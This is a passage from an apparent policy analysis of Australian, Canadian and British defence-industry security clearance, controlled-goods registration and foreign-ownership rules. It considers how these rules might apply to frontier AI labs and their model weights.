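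The first 219 approvals took an average of 198 days, ranging from two days to 534. In the first half of 2021 the average rose to about 11 months, possibly because the department was working through its oldest cases. The department had advertised a wait of up to three months for Entry level and up to six for higher levels. It met those times for 132 of the 657 approvals, or one in five. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the department, because the advertised times applied only to firms that already had the necessary clearances and accreditations.

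Extra staff let the department approve far more applications. The program had 18 staff and contractors in 2019–20 and 70 the following year, while its spending rose from A$1.2 million to A$10 million. The department approved 445 applications in the first half of 2021, about twice as many as in the previous 21 months.

The department did much less to check on firms after they joined. By March 2021 it had completed deep-dive audits of four of the program's more than 500 members, and none of the audits tested whether a firm's security controls worked. Only one of the four firms agreed to make all the recommended improvements. In June 2021, 27 per cent of newer members' annual reports were overdue, and the auditors found no evidence that officials had analysed the reports they did receive. The department investigated only one of the 294 security incidents that members reported between January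 and November 2020, although it classed 172 of them as major.

More seriously, the department's own review of old records had found in 2019 that thirteen companies had contracts for work at SECRET or above without the required membership or accreditation. Officials reported nine of these cases as major security incidents. Most of the nine companies had been doing the work for between 16 months and five and a half years. By June 2021 only one of them had become a member, and five had not applied. The department had imposed no penalties and had given some of the companies more contracts.

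The review covered 131 applications that the old database listed as "in progress", so its violation rate cannot be generalised to all Defence contractors. But it showed that companies could work on secret projects for years without membership.

An internal review of Defence's work with universities in 2020 found that some officials also put too much trust in membership. They assumed that member universities had good security and did not do their own checks. Yet the program did little to audit universities, which it considered a low priority.

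### What the department changed

The department accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations. It had already begun an improvement plan in October 2020, according to the Parliament of Australia, and it rewrote the program's policy in February 2022. The auditors had complained that officials had no clear procedure for dealing with violations, and the current version of the policy sets out steps from informal advice to termination. The department has also launched a "Return to Compliance Program" for firms with persistent problems.

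A parliamentary committee then followed up on the audit. Industry witnesses all considered the program essential, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP*. In a June 2023 statement, Julian Hill, who chaired Parliament's defence subcommittee, said the audit had raised "serious concerns" about how the department ran the program and handled violations (Medianet, 2023).

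The committee asked the Australian Department of Defence to estimate how many contracts required membership, and how many should have required it but did not. In its reply, the department described new procedures for managing data and a new customer relationship system. The online portal opened in December 2023, replacing an application process that officials tracked in a spreadsheet. Better records should make it easier to spot a contractor without membership, but they are not evidence that officials have become more willing to impose penalties.

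### Membership and waiting times today

In August 2025 the program had more than 1,400 members, and the department expected it to reach 2,000 that year. By July 2026 the department counted more than 2,000 companies, but this figure included applicants, so membership may still have been below 2,000.

The Australian Department of Defence advised in a 2025 brochure that an application generally takes 90 to 180 days. This range is guidance, not a measured average, and may be optimistic for some applicants. In a 2025 notice about its backlog, the department blamed the delays on high demand and a change in how it delivered the program. In July 2026, it was still adding resources to deal with the backlog.

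Firms can apply without a Defence contract, but they are likely to wait longest. When the department introduced a priority system in January 2021, it put firms supporting current military operations first and those with no link to Defence last. By then it had approved 165 of 428 applications from the first group and 21 of 285 from the last. The 2025 notice lists similar criteria, including whether a firm holds a Defence contract or is bidding for one.

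## Canada's Contract Security Program and Controlled Goods Program

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the federal government's central purchasing department, runs two security programs for private firms. The Contract Security Program clears firms that need sensitive government information for a contract. The Controlled Goods Program registers anyone who holds certain military goods or technology, including firms that have never sold anything to the government.

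A company that writes flight-control software for military drones could fall under both programs. If the air force hired it to study Secret flight recordings, it would need clearance for that contract. It would also have to register as a holder of controlled goods, because Canada's list covers software specially designed for military drones. It would have to register even if it had funded the software itself and had no customers.

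### Getting clearance for a contract

Before inviting bids, the government official in charge of a project fills in a checklist of its security requirements. PSPC reviews the checklist and supplies the security clauses for the contract.

Firms usually get clearance through a sponsor, which can be a federal procurement, security or project officer; a cleared firm that needs a subcontractor for a current contract; or a foreign government's security authority. Officials also grant clearance to firms that bid on contracts with security requirements. This makes the Canadian system a little more open than British sponsorship, but a firm still needs a specific tender to bid on.

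PSPC grants three types of clearance:

| Clearance | What the firm may see | Minimum screening | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional security clearance | Sensitive material needed to prepare a bid | Company security officer and the bid staff who need access | Until the bidding stage ends |
| Designated organization screening | Protected A and B | Company security officer; sometimes owners and partners | Up to two years |
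| Facility security clearance | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret and foreign equivalents | Company security officer and the senior officials PSPC selects | Up to one year |

Protected C material requires enhanced screening. Despite its name, the Canadian facility security clearance belongs to an organization, not a building.

PSPC can screen anyone with influence over a firm, including owners, partners, directors and executives, whatever the level of the work. It treats each subsidiary as a separate organization that needs its own clearance, so a frontier lab's Canadian subsidiary could not rely on a clearance held by a sister company. Officials might also examine the subsidiary's ownership in more detail.

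Once the firm has clearance, its security officer can request screening for employees who need access. For Protected A and B material, employees need reliability status, which requires five years of background history and normally lasts ten years. A Secret clearance also lasts ten years, and a Top Secret clearance lasts five. An employee's clearance may still have years left when the firm's clearance is due for renewal.

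Someone with legal authority to bind the firm must also sign a security agreement with the government. The agreement sets out the terms of the clearance and the grounds on which officials can suspend or revoke it. PSPC charges nothing for screening and does not allow firms to charge their employees or subcontractors for it. Firms pay for their own security measures, and PSPC advises them not to sign a contract until they understand the likely cost.

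PSPC must approve subcontractors at every level of the supply chain. To make this easier for very small firms, a main contractor can hold the screenings for a few of a subcontractor's employees. Those employees must work at a government site or on the main contractor's approved premises, and the subcontractor itself cannot keep any of the material.

### Approving the premises

PSPC clears the firm before the government awards the contract but approves the firm's document storage afterwards. A Canadian firm with a signed contract may therefore have to wait for an inspector before it can start work at its own office. British officials finish their site assessment before the award.

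The firm needs this storage approval, called document safeguarding capability, before it can get approval for its computers. It also needs it before it can get approval to manufacture or repair sensitive products, destroy documents or store material in bulk.

Inspectors assume that an intruder with enough time can defeat almost any physical barrier, so a firm's barriers must delay an intruder until guards or police can arrive. Public Services and Procurement Canada requires increasingly restricted zones, from a public area to a high-security zone if necessary, and helps firms plan them. A lab can protect model weights in a similar way by limiting how fast data can leave its network, which gives staff more time to notice a theft.

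### When the clearance ends

PSPC does not renew a clearance just because a firm has kept its security in good order. The firm must also be:

- working on a contract or subcontract with security requirements;
- taking part in an international program with security requirements; or
- bidding, within the past year, on work that will lead to a contract with such requirements.

Otherwise, officials end the clearance when its current period runs out. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 3*, apparently an older version of the rules, also let a firm stay cleared if it held a standing offer, an arrangement under which the government can place orders later. The current manual does not include this option.

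A frontier lab might receive clearance to test its model on Secret data. Within a year of finishing the project, it could lose that clearance. Inspections would then end and the government could no longer demand improvements, even though the model might have become far more attractive to thieves by then.

Officials can also suspend a firm's clearance for poor security, false information, unresolved foreign influence, refusing entry to an inspector or being unreachable after changing its contact details. During a suspension, the department that placed the contract decides whether the firm may continue its existing work. If PSPC revokes the clearance, it recommends ending all the firm's sensitive contracts. It must also give reasons and explain how the firm can challenge the decision.

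### Who must register to hold controlled goods

The Controlled Goods Program applies with or without a contract. The Government of Canada's *Defence Production Act* (1985) prohibits anyone from knowingly examining, possessing or transferring a controlled good unless they are registered or exempt. The definition of "transfer" includes disclosing a good's content in any manner, so a company could break the law by showing a controlled design to an unregistered supplier.

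The program has more than 4,500 registrants, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *About the Controlled Goods Program*. Canada has close to 600 defence firms, according to the 2026 defence industrial strategy. Registrants include individuals and other organizations, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the program clearly covers many people and firms outside the core defence industry.

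The Government of Canada's *Controlled Goods Regulations* (2001) allow companies to apply for registration if they are incorporated in Canada or authorized to do business there. Individuals must do business in Canada and be citizens or permanent residents who live there. The applicant describes its controlled goods, lists the places where it will keep them, and names its directors and anyone who owns 20 per cent or more of its voting shares. Officials then assess how likely the applicant is to transfer the goods to someone who is neither registered nor exempt.

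Registration lasts up to five years, and a firm cannot transfer it to another company. A firm must tell the government 32 business days before anyone acquires at least 20 per cent of it, or within one business day of learning about the acquisition, if that is later. Officials therefore get some warning of a new owner even when the firm has no government work.

### The designated official and the security plan

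Each registrant appoints a designated official, who must be a Canadian citizen or permanent resident living in Canada. The government assesses this person before the appointment and at least every five years. The designated official assesses the firm's employees, who must consent, and decides how much access each may have. The firm must follow that decision.

These assessments cover an employee's previous five years, including any criminal record, addresses, jobs, finances, travel outside Canada and the United States, and significant relationships. If the designated official thinks an employee poses a high risk, the government must do its own assessment. Otherwise the firm does most of the vetting. This is faster and cheaper than having government officials vet every employee, but the designated official has to judge colleagues and may lack intelligence that the government holds.

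The firm cannot approve its temporary foreign workers, international students or visitors in this way, and must apply to the government for an exemption for each of them. An exemption lasts at most three years. Temporary workers and students must also provide criminal record checks from every other country where they have lived in the past five years. Staff of American companies registered under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US controls on military exports, are exempt once they have shown the Canadian firm proof of their status and eligibility.

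A registrant must have a written security plan for every place in Canada where it keeps controlled goods. The plan covers:

- how the firm controls access to the goods and their transfer;
- how it reports and investigates breaches;
- who is responsible for security;
- what it teaches staff and visitors about handling the goods.

The firm must report an actual or potential breach within three days of discovering it. It also keeps records of the goods it receives, transfers and disposes of, and every six months it sends the government the names of people its designated official has assessed. The regulations do not set a specific standard for locks, alarms or computer security, so two registrants could protect similar technology very differently.

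### Inspections and penalties

To check compliance, inspectors may enter any place at any reasonable time, question people and demand documents. They may also detain or remove controlled goods until the firm complies, and order the person in charge of a site to take any measures the inspectors consider appropriate.

Officials must suspend a registration if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the firm poses an undue risk of transferring goods to an unauthorized person. Under the Government of Canada's regulations, the firm then has 30 days to satisfy officials that the grounds no longer exist. If it does not, officials must revoke the registration.

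Illegally possessing or transferring controlled goods can lead to a fine of up to C$2 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. Under the statute, each day an offence continues counts as a separate offence. A director who authorized or knowingly went along with the offence can be convicted even if the company is not prosecuted. These penalties would matter even to a frontier lab with no defence business.

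### Whether the list covers AI models

The Controlled Goods List, a schedule to the Act, covers US military items controlled under ITAR, goods made with controlled US technical data, and parts of Canada's export control list. The items from the export control list include weapons, military vehicles and aircraft, missile technology and some space equipment, along with related software and technology. Some goods on the export control list, such as military ferries, are on the Controlled Goods List only if ITAR controls them.

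The schedule does not mention AI models or weights, so a lab would have to check whether its model fits one of the entries for software or technology. The Government of Canada's *Identifying controlled goods* makes the firm responsible for this check. Being digital would not exclude a model, since the government's *Controlled Goods Program roadmap* includes technical data among controlled goods. It is less clear whether weights count as "software", "technology" or neither, because they are learned numbers that a separate program loads and runs.

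Most of the software entries depend on what the software was designed to do. The Government of Canada's *Group 2 Schedule guidance*, updated in September 2025, lists software "specially designed or modified" for military offensive cyber operations. The entry covers related reconnaissance software but excludes vulnerability disclosure and non-military responses to cyber incidents. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside this entry even if it were very good at breaking into computers, because its developer did not design it for military attacks. If the developer trained a special version for a military cyber unit, that version's weights could well be controlled, while the original remained uncontrolled.

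A model could also qualify if a company adapted it to make a civilian drone perform the functions of a controlled military one. The list also includes software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if it was not specially designed for military use. Officials could argue that this entry covers a general model able to make such calculations. The more natural reading is that it covers only software made for that purpose, since otherwise it might include ordinary scientific programs.

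Controlled technology includes technology "required" to develop, produce or use controlled goods. A model trained on a defence company's controlled drawings might be able to reproduce parts of them. The company would have to consider whether giving someone the weights, or even access to the model, would disclose the content of the drawings. A model trained only on public information would raise this problem less often.

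The current list might therefore cover some military versions of a model but probably not the commercial model they are based on. The cabinet could change this without a new Act, because it can amend the list by regulation if two ministers, including the foreign minister, recommend it. The list also includes US-origin goods controlled by ITAR "as amended from time to time", so if the United States added model weights to ITAR, copies of American weights in Canada would become controlled goods there too.

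Listing a commercial model's weights as controlled goods would affect many people besides its developer. The Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How do I get a security clearance*, a guide for exporters, explains that a firm can possess controlled goods "physically or constructively". A lab that rented servers would probably still possess its weights, and the data centre operator might also need to register. If the listing covered a model whose weights were already public, researchers who had downloaded it would need registration or an exemption. Officials would also have to decide whether selling access to a model over the internet disclosed its "content", since customers receive its answers but not its weights.

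### How long firms wait

PSPC's performance figures from the 2010s show that Canadian clearances became faster but remained slow for secret work. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Contract Security Program* compared average processing times at the beginning and end of a six-year period:

| Approval | Average days, 2011–12 | Average days, 2016–17 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Designated organization screening | 112 | 50 |
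| Facility security clearance, Secret | 258 | 139 |
| Document storage, Protected B | 196 | 106 |
| Document storage, Secret | 256 | 233 |

In 2016–17, a firm that obtained a Secret clearance and then Secret storage approval in the average time for each would have waited about a year. The improvement is still notable because the number of registered organizations rose from 11,807 to 20,808 over the same period.

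Other parts of the process got worse. PSPC returned 81 per cent of its non-electronic security checklists within 15 days in 2011–12, but only 46 per cent in 2016–17. Departments need these checklists for their tenders, so a delay can hold up every bidder. Some clearance work was also redundant. PSPC estimated that for one in five screenings of contractors' staff, another department screened the same person.

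The evaluators worried that the program mostly measured its success by speed, although its purpose was to protect information. They recommended a framework for balancing security with service to clients. Managers replied that this was unnecessary because they had met or exceeded their published screening times for four quarters in a row. By then, they were returning 80 to 90 per cent of checklists on time, which they credited to paperless processing, a more stable workforce and simpler procedures.

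It is harder to judge how well the program protected information. The evaluators counted five security breaches in six years, all of which the program considered low risk. But they suggested making company security officers more aware of their duty to report breaches, so some may have gone unreported. The program denied only 89 screening applications in that time, although it was completing about 140,000 requests a year by the end. This could mean that firms put forward few unsuitable people, that some applicants withdrew, or that the checks were not very demanding.

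More recently, the Controlled Goods Program has also fallen behind on applications. An undated notice in the Government of Canada's *Register in the Controlled Goods Program* describes a temporary surge in applications and processing times "significantly longer" than the standard 32 business days. Staff are giving priority to registrations closest to expiring. This helps existing registrants stay within the law, but probably means a longer wait for new applicants, who cannot legally handle controlled goods until they are registered or exempt.

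### The promise of faster clearances

By September 2025, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) had announced a first phase of changes to its screening process, according to its page *Security requirements for contracting with the Government of Canada*. *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) acknowledges that the government needs to "greatly accelerate" security clearances and the approval of secure industry-run facilities. It commits the government to investing in faster clearances for defence workers and creating a clear, standard way to approve those facilities.

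The strategy's chapter on relations with industry sets no deadline or target waiting time for these changes. But in the part on buying from Canadian firms, ministers promised that by summer 2026 they would publish a framework for choosing strategic partners.

A standard process for approving facilities could help firms that now need a new approval for each site and contract. It would help most if one approval could cover several contracts with similar risks, but the strategy's commitment on secure facilities does not include this.

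In June 2026, the federal Office of the Procurement Ombud found that the main reforms to defence buying were still "in their initial stages" (*Turning Complexity into Capability*, 2026). That assessment covers procurement as a whole, including the new strategy and a new defence purchasing agency, so it is only indirect evidence about clearances. To judge the promise, firms would need recent processing times to compare with those from 2016–17.

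### Three ways into a security program

A government can bring a private firm under security rules by sponsoring it for a contract, as in Canada's Contract Security Program, by letting it volunteer, as in Australia's open membership, or by requiring it by law to register, as in Canada's Controlled Goods Program.

The British system, Canada's Contract Security Program and, in practice, the higher levels of Australian membership rely on sponsorship. This lets a government concentrate on firms that will handle its secrets. Officials know what the firm will hold and can write specific protections into the contract. The firm gets access to classified work and, in most cases, to government vetting for its staff. But newcomers may struggle to find a sponsor, and the government loses its authority over the firm's security when the work ends.

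Open membership lets Australia get to know a firm and improve its basic security before it needs the firm for a contract. The firm receives training and threat advice and can prepare for defence work. But the government must process applications from firms it may never hire, and Australia's backlog after 2019 showed how quickly this can overwhelm a small staff. Firms can also decide that membership is not worth the trouble, so the most valuable targets may never join.

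Compulsory registration covers even firms that do not want government business. Officials learn which firms hold a dangerous technology, where they keep it and who owns the firms, and inspectors get legal powers to act on that information. Registration permits a firm to hold and trade the technology, and registered suppliers and customers can rely on that permission, but it does not entitle the firm to see government secrets. The government must also define the technology broadly enough to include general-purpose models, but not so broadly that thousands of ordinary users could have to register.

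Registration is the only one of the three that could protect weights a frontier lab made for itself without depending on a government contract or the lab's consent. Canada's version would need stronger technical rules to do this well, because its assessments are designed to stop registrants from giving controlled goods to unauthorized people. A lab could pass them all while a foreign intelligence service copied its weights through a network flaw.

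## How the three programs judge foreign ownership

Before a government trusts a company with secrets, it checks who owns the company. An owner can appoint directors, decide who works on a project and ask to see the results, so a foreign owner could obtain secrets without breaking in.

Officials call this risk foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). It exists when a foreign government, company or person has the power to direct a company's management or operations, even if it has never done so. Unused power counts because an owner that has left a company alone for years could start giving orders as soon as its own government demanded it.

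The three governments word the definition differently. For the UK Ministry of Defence, the foreign interest must be able to direct the company in a way that may harm British national security. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework (DSPF)*, any direct or indirect power over management or operations is enough, whether or not it may harm national security. An older fact sheet, the Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI)* (2023), requires possible harm, but it also covers power that comes from a contract and power that the holder cannot yet exercise. For example, a foreign bank with the right to appoint directors if a company missed a loan payment would have this kind of power before any payment was late. Canadian officials assess the degree of foreign authority, ownership, control or influence over a company.

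### One company in three countries

Suppose an American frontier lab has subsidiaries in London, Canberra and Ottawa. The parent owns 94 per cent of each subsidiary, and a Gulf state's investment fund owns the other 6 per cent. Each board has six directors: two citizens of the host country who live there, three American executives from the parent, and one director chosen by the fund. The host government wants the subsidiary to test the parent's AI model on SECRET data at its own office. The parent's engineers manage the subsidiary's computers from California.

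All three subsidiaries are under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) because the parent has enough votes to replace their boards. This does not rule them out, since all three governments accept some foreign-owned companies. Officials would have to decide which changes would make the risk acceptable.

### The UK: British directors and the 5 per cent rule

At least half of a cleared company's directors must be British nationals who legally reside in the UK. The London subsidiary has two out of six, so it would fail. It could replace one of the Americans with a qualifying British director to reach three out of six, but an evenly split board must have a British chair with a casting vote. If the parent wanted to keep all its own people on the board, it could instead add two qualifying British directors, making four out of eight, and again appoint a British chair.

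A British citizen living in California would not count towards the required half. A dual national living in the UK would count if one nationality was British, "subject to any restrictions", which the ministry does not list. The UK Government's 2018 rules applied the requirement to every director with voting or decision-making rights, including non-executive directors. Under those rules, the fund's director would count as a foreign member even without a job at the company.

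The ministry may require four of the subsidiary's six directors to be British if the work concerns critical national infrastructure or if the company must hold particularly large quantities of classified material. The ministry gives no figure for "particularly large", so officials have discretion. An AI company might soon hold that much, because a single test dataset could contain thousands of recordings.

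The board rule limits the parent's power but does not remove it. British directors could refuse to send secret files to California, but a shareholder with 94 per cent of the votes can normally replace them. The company would have to report the new directors immediately, so officials would probably notice the change. The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), the ministry's office for clearing sites, would then repeat its checks and could withdraw the clearance.

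ISAC also has to judge the owners themselves. It looks at the company, its foreign owners and their governments, and considers:

- any evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK;
- any record of transferring technology without permission;
- the type and sensitivity of the material the site will hold;
- the nature and extent of the foreign power over the company;
- how much of the company a foreign government or other party owns or controls.

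The American parent has far more power over the subsidiary than the fund does, but the United States is a close British ally. The fund has only a small stake, but a state owns it, so that state's record on espionage and technology transfer would matter. The ministry does not publish how much weight each factor carries. Officials might accept the fund as a shareholder but object to its seat on the board. They must also consider what the UK has promised other governments in security agreements, which could affect the result if the test data came from an ally.

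Once cleared, the company must immediately report, in advance where possible, any foreign purchase that would raise one foreign holder's stake to 5 per cent or more of its stock. Officials would already know about the fund's 6 per cent from their first assessment. If the fund had owned 4 per cent then and later bought another 2 per cent, the company would have had to report the purchase. Reaching 5 per cent gives officials a chance to reconsider the clearance but does not bar the investor.

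The 5 per cent threshold refers to the supplier's own stock, so it is unclear whether it would apply if the fund bought 6 per cent of the American parent instead. The subsidiary would still have to report the purchase if it might affect its security status, but its staff would first have to recognise that possibility. This could matter for frontier labs, which often raise money through a parent company.

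The company must also report when it gives a foreign or dual national a post with influence over who works on secret projects. Appointing a dual national can therefore help a company meet the board rule and still have to be reported. The nationality of ordinary staff is a separate matter. The 2018 rules also limited how many foreign nationals a parent could transfer to its British subsidiary, but the ministry's current section on foreign ownership does not include that limit.

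If another company bought the subsidiary, its secret contracts would pass to the new owner only after the ministry and ISAC were satisfied that the owner could protect the material. These duties apply only to suppliers with clearance. A lab without secret work could sell a quarter of its shares to the fund without telling ISAC, though the government might still examine the purchase under the National Security and Investment Act.

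### Australia: disclosure without a published limit

To join Australia's program, a company must "satisfy Defence requirements" on foreign ownership, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Applying for DISP Membership* (2025). The department does not publish what would satisfy them. Its public policy sets no maximum foreign shareholding and no quota of Australian directors.

Instead, the company makes a detailed declaration about its foreign connections. The Australian Department of Defence's *How to Complete a DISP Membership Application* (2025) explains the online form, which the Canberra subsidiary might answer as follows:

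| What the company must declare | The subsidiary's answer |
|---|---|
| Foreign holdings that add up to 20% or more | Yes, 100% |
| Holdings of 40% or more between two or more foreign holders | Yes, the parent and the fund |
| Foreign control or influence over operations | Yes, the parent and perhaps the fund |
| Foreign persons on the board or in senior management | Yes, four directors |
| Foreign power over the choice of directors or managers | Yes, the parent |
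| Directors or managers who also work for a foreign entity | Yes, at least the three Americans |
| Foreign agreements worth 20% or more of last year's revenue | Yes, if the parent pays for most of its research |
| Foreign agreements that do not involve money | Yes, if it uses the parent's model and engineers without charge |
| Foreign debts or guarantees above 20% of net worth | Depends on loans from the parent |
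| 20% or more of last year's revenue from one foreign entity | Yes, if the parent is its main customer |

A company that reaches one of these percentages must give details, but the department can still accept it. The questions about debts, contracts and revenue cover influence that a list of shareholders would not show. For example, a company with only Australian shareholders could still depend on one foreign customer for its survival.

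Dual citizens count as foreign persons on this form, so the subsidiary would have to declare five foreign directors if one of its two Australian directors also had American citizenship. The British board rule, by contrast, accepts dual nationals as British.

The current form also adds small foreign holdings together. An older PDF form, the Australian Department of Defence's *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence* (2023), applied the 20 per cent test to a single foreign holder and its associates, such as relatives and business partners. Four unrelated foreign investors with 5 per cent each would not have reached 20 per cent on the old form, but they do now. The January 2026 policy still lists the PDF form for members that want to upgrade, so a company could see both versions.

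Officials use the declaration to rate each member's foreign ownership risk, and Defence contract managers can look up the rating. The subsidiary could therefore become a member and still lose a contract because a project's manager considered that risk too high.

The subsidiary's full board could not approve the annual security report because it has four foreign directors, and the Australian Department of Defence's fact sheet for members requires approval by a board or equivalent body of Australian citizens. The fact sheet is stricter than the policy it cites, which requires only the agreement of the company's executive or an equivalent of the board. A committee of the two Australian directors might be enough, if officials accepted it as equivalent to a board. One of those directors could also serve as chief security officer, who must be an Australian citizen.

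Members also may not store or process Defence data in countries where foreign governments have ways to access it. This would probably stop the subsidiary from using the parent's servers in California for this work. Officials might ask whether data on an Australian server was safe if American engineers could still log in to it.

After joining, the subsidiary would have to report changes in ownership, restructuring and significant business with foreign entities. The public policy sets no minimum percentage for reporting a change in ownership. The subsidiary would also have to submit a new declaration if its foreign ownership might change. If the fund began negotiating for a second board seat, the company should probably tell officials before signing anything.

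The Australian lawyers Brennan and Dorman warn in *DISP membership* (2026) that a company that fails the ownership tests cannot join the program, however good its technology is. They advise foreign companies to review their corporate structure and governance before entering the market. Some foreign companies avoid the problem at first by working as subcontractors to a large Australian firm, which may be able to share some information with them if Australia recognises their home clearances.

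### Canada: the contract decides

In Canada, officials might examine the Ottawa subsidiary's ownership in detail for some contracts but not others. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) must evaluate foreign ownership when a contract involves classified material from NATO or a foreign government, or communications security material such as encryption equipment. The department's Contract Security Program can order evaluations in other cases.

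Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) explains that the department that wants the work done sets the security requirements. The department's description of the job therefore largely determines whether officials examine the company's owners. They might not need to if the subsidiary tested its model only on Canadian recordings, but they would if the data included classified NATO recordings.

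A broader rule in Public Services and Procurement Canada's procurement notice *PN 106R1* requires an evaluation whenever an outsider appears to have a high degree of dominance or authority over a Canadian facility. A parent with 94 per cent of the shares seems to fit that description, so the subsidiary should prepare for an evaluation whatever the source of the data. An existing Secret clearance would not exempt it.

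The result is valid only for that contract, and only while the degree of foreign influence stays the same. Officials must repeat the evaluation if the company gets a new owner or restructures. If they find a serious risk, they discuss with the company and the client department how to reduce it. PSPC and the client department must both accept the remaining risk.

Canada has no quota for directors. Its strictest ownership rule applies when a subsidiary wants to store classified material at its own site, as this one does. The parent must either hold a facility security clearance at the same level or have no access to the material. *It Was Just a Simple Corporate Restructure…*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, explains that only Canadian companies are eligible for Canadian clearance. An American parent would therefore need an American clearance that Canadian officials recognised, or the subsidiary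 would have to deny it access to the material.

The Canadian manual does not describe what exclusion involves in practice. For the Ottawa subsidiary, it would probably start with control of the computers, because someone who administers a computer can usually read what is on it. The subsidiary would need its own cleared administrators in Canada and would have to block the engineers in California from its systems. It would also have to leave secret test results out of its reports to the parent. The three American directors would then oversee the company without being able to see its most sensitive work.

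Exclusion could also apply to model weights. If the subsidiary trained a version of the model on Secret data, it could not send the new weights back to California, because they might reveal something about that data. The parent would still have the original weights, so the rule would protect the government's data from the parent but would not make the parent's copy of the model any safer from a foreign intelligence service.

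Officials may also want to screen the subsidiary's directors. Mondaq's *New Contract Security Manual for Sensitive Government of Canada Contracts* explains that a company's key senior officials include its owners and any directors, officers, executives or partners with control or influence over it. This could include the fund's director, even though the fund has only 6 per cent of the shares. But only people located in Canada can get Canadian clearances, according to Fasken. Officials would have to decide whether a director in California or the Gulf could rely on a foreign clearance or accept a limited role, or would have to leave the board.

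A company can also create an ownership problem by accident. Fasken warns that a company can lose its clearance if a reorganization, even one meant to save tax, changes the level of foreign influence. If officials terminate the clearance, the company is automatically in default on its contract. The Ottawa subsidiary should therefore talk to PSPC before the parent moves its shares to another holding company, even if the same people remain in charge.

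### Measures that let a foreign owner stay

It is hard to find out what officials have accepted from particular companies in return for clearance. British suppliers, for instance, may not publicise that they have clearance. The best-documented examples come from British government orders allowing share purchases on conditions. These orders deal with similar risks but were made under a different law, so they are only indirect evidence of what ISAC would accept.

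When Emirates Telecommunications Group invested in Vodafone, the British government required the companies to form a national security committee to oversee sensitive operations, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. In the Agile Analog and Delin Ventures case, some board members had to obtain British security vetting. The Record reported that the Chinese buyer of IsotopX, which makes scientific instruments, had to add a chief security officer with British vetting to the senior management team.

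The government has sometimes gone further by imposing conditions on a company's board. Mondaq's *The Art of Keeping Calm* cites a case involving EDF and GE Oil & Gas Marine as an example of adding government observers or government-appointed directors. In another case, involving Sichuan Development and Ligeance Aerospace, the buyer's representatives had to leave the board.

A company can also move its sensitive work into a separate business, which Crowell & Moring's *Investing in UK Defence* calls a "SecureCo". The London subsidiary might set one up with its own staff and computers and a mostly British board on which the fund has no seat. The rest of the lab could carry on as before. The separate company would receive a copy of the model and keep any version it trained on secret data. This would be expensive because the separate company would need engineers who could run the model without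 help from California and would have to bring in each new version as the parent released it.

### Fixed limits or individual judgement

Lawyers who advise on these rules complain that outcomes are hard to predict. In Canada, Fasken warns that assessments and remedies "may vary considerably between contractors", even when the owner comes from a close ally such as the United States. Brennan and Dorman write that Australia's program can be "opaque" for newcomers. Law firms sell advice on the rules, so they have some interest in making them sound difficult, but the published policies support the complaint. A company cannot look up how much foreign ownership Canada or Australia will accept. A British company can check its board against a clear rule, but if ISAC refuses the company, officials may be unable to explain why.

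Evaluators of Canada's Contract Security Program also saw a need for a more systematic approach. They recommended that Public Services and Procurement Canada have a risk framework that would include an approach to foreign ownership, to reduce the risk of unauthorized access to sensitive information.

In 2021 a sub-committee of British members of Parliament proposed a simpler rule for investment in the defence supply chain, under which the government would publish a list of friendly countries and bar investors from everywhere else, according to WiredGov's *Foreign Involvement in the Defence Supply Chain*. The sub-committee's chair, Richard Drax, argued that naming those countries would give businesses more clarity, according to Army Technology's *Bar Russia, China from investing in UK defence supply chain*. If officials used such a list for clearances, the American parent would almost certainly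 pass, and the fund would pass only if its country was on the list.

A list would be predictable but crude. It would treat a 6 per cent stake without a board seat the same as a 60 per cent stake, and it could miss an investor from a friendly country who was acting for someone else. Under a fixed limit on foreign shares, an investor could stay just below the limit and gain influence through a loan or a large contract.

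The risk also depends on the work. An American parent might be acceptable for a company that tests a model on old radar recordings, but not for one that handles codes Canada shares with nobody. Officials may also have intelligence about an investor that they cannot publish. These are good reasons to judge each company individually, but not to make companies guess which changes officials usually accept. Governments could publish common solutions without naming the companies that used them. The Ottawa subsidiary could then find out, before spending money on a bid, whether separate computers and Canadian administrators would probably be enough.

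## The UK National Security and Investment Act

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* may apply even to companies without clearance, which are not bound by the ownership rules of the clearance programs. It lets the British government examine the purchase of almost any company or technology connected with the UK, and ministers can block the purchase or attach conditions to it. The Act took full effect in January 2022 and applies to British as well as foreign buyers. The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office reviews the deals, and a minister makes the decisions. That minister has been Louise Haigh since July 2026, according to *UK FDI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

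### Which purchases the government can examine

The government can examine a deal if a buyer gains control of a company or other organisation. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* defines control broadly. A buyer gains it by:

- increasing its shares or votes to more than 25 per cent, to more than 50 per cent, or to 75 per cent or more;
- acquiring enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution;
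- becoming able to influence the company's policy "materially", which a small shareholder might do through a seat on the board.

The Act covers a foreign company if it operates in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there. It would therefore cover an American frontier lab with British customers, even if the lab had no British office.

A buyer must notify the government before crossing one of the percentage thresholds, or gaining the power to pass or block resolutions, in a company that does certain sensitive work in the UK. Regulations describe that work under 17 headings, which the UK Government (2025) listed in a consultation. Eight are technologies: AI, robotics, advanced materials, computing hardware, quantum technology, synthetic biology, cryptographic authentication, and satellites and space. Five are kinds of infrastructure: nuclear power, energy, transport, communications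 and data. The other four are defence, goods with military or dual uses, critical suppliers to government, and suppliers to the emergency services.

The buyer must get approval before completing a notifiable deal. A deal completed without approval is legally void, and the buyer may have committed an offence. White & Case puts the maximum penalty at £10 million or 5 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone materially affected can apply for approval afterwards, and the deal becomes valid if the government grants it.

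For other deals, the buyer, the seller or the company itself can notify the government voluntarily. The main reason to do so is that the government can otherwise reopen a deal years after it closes.

### From notification to final order

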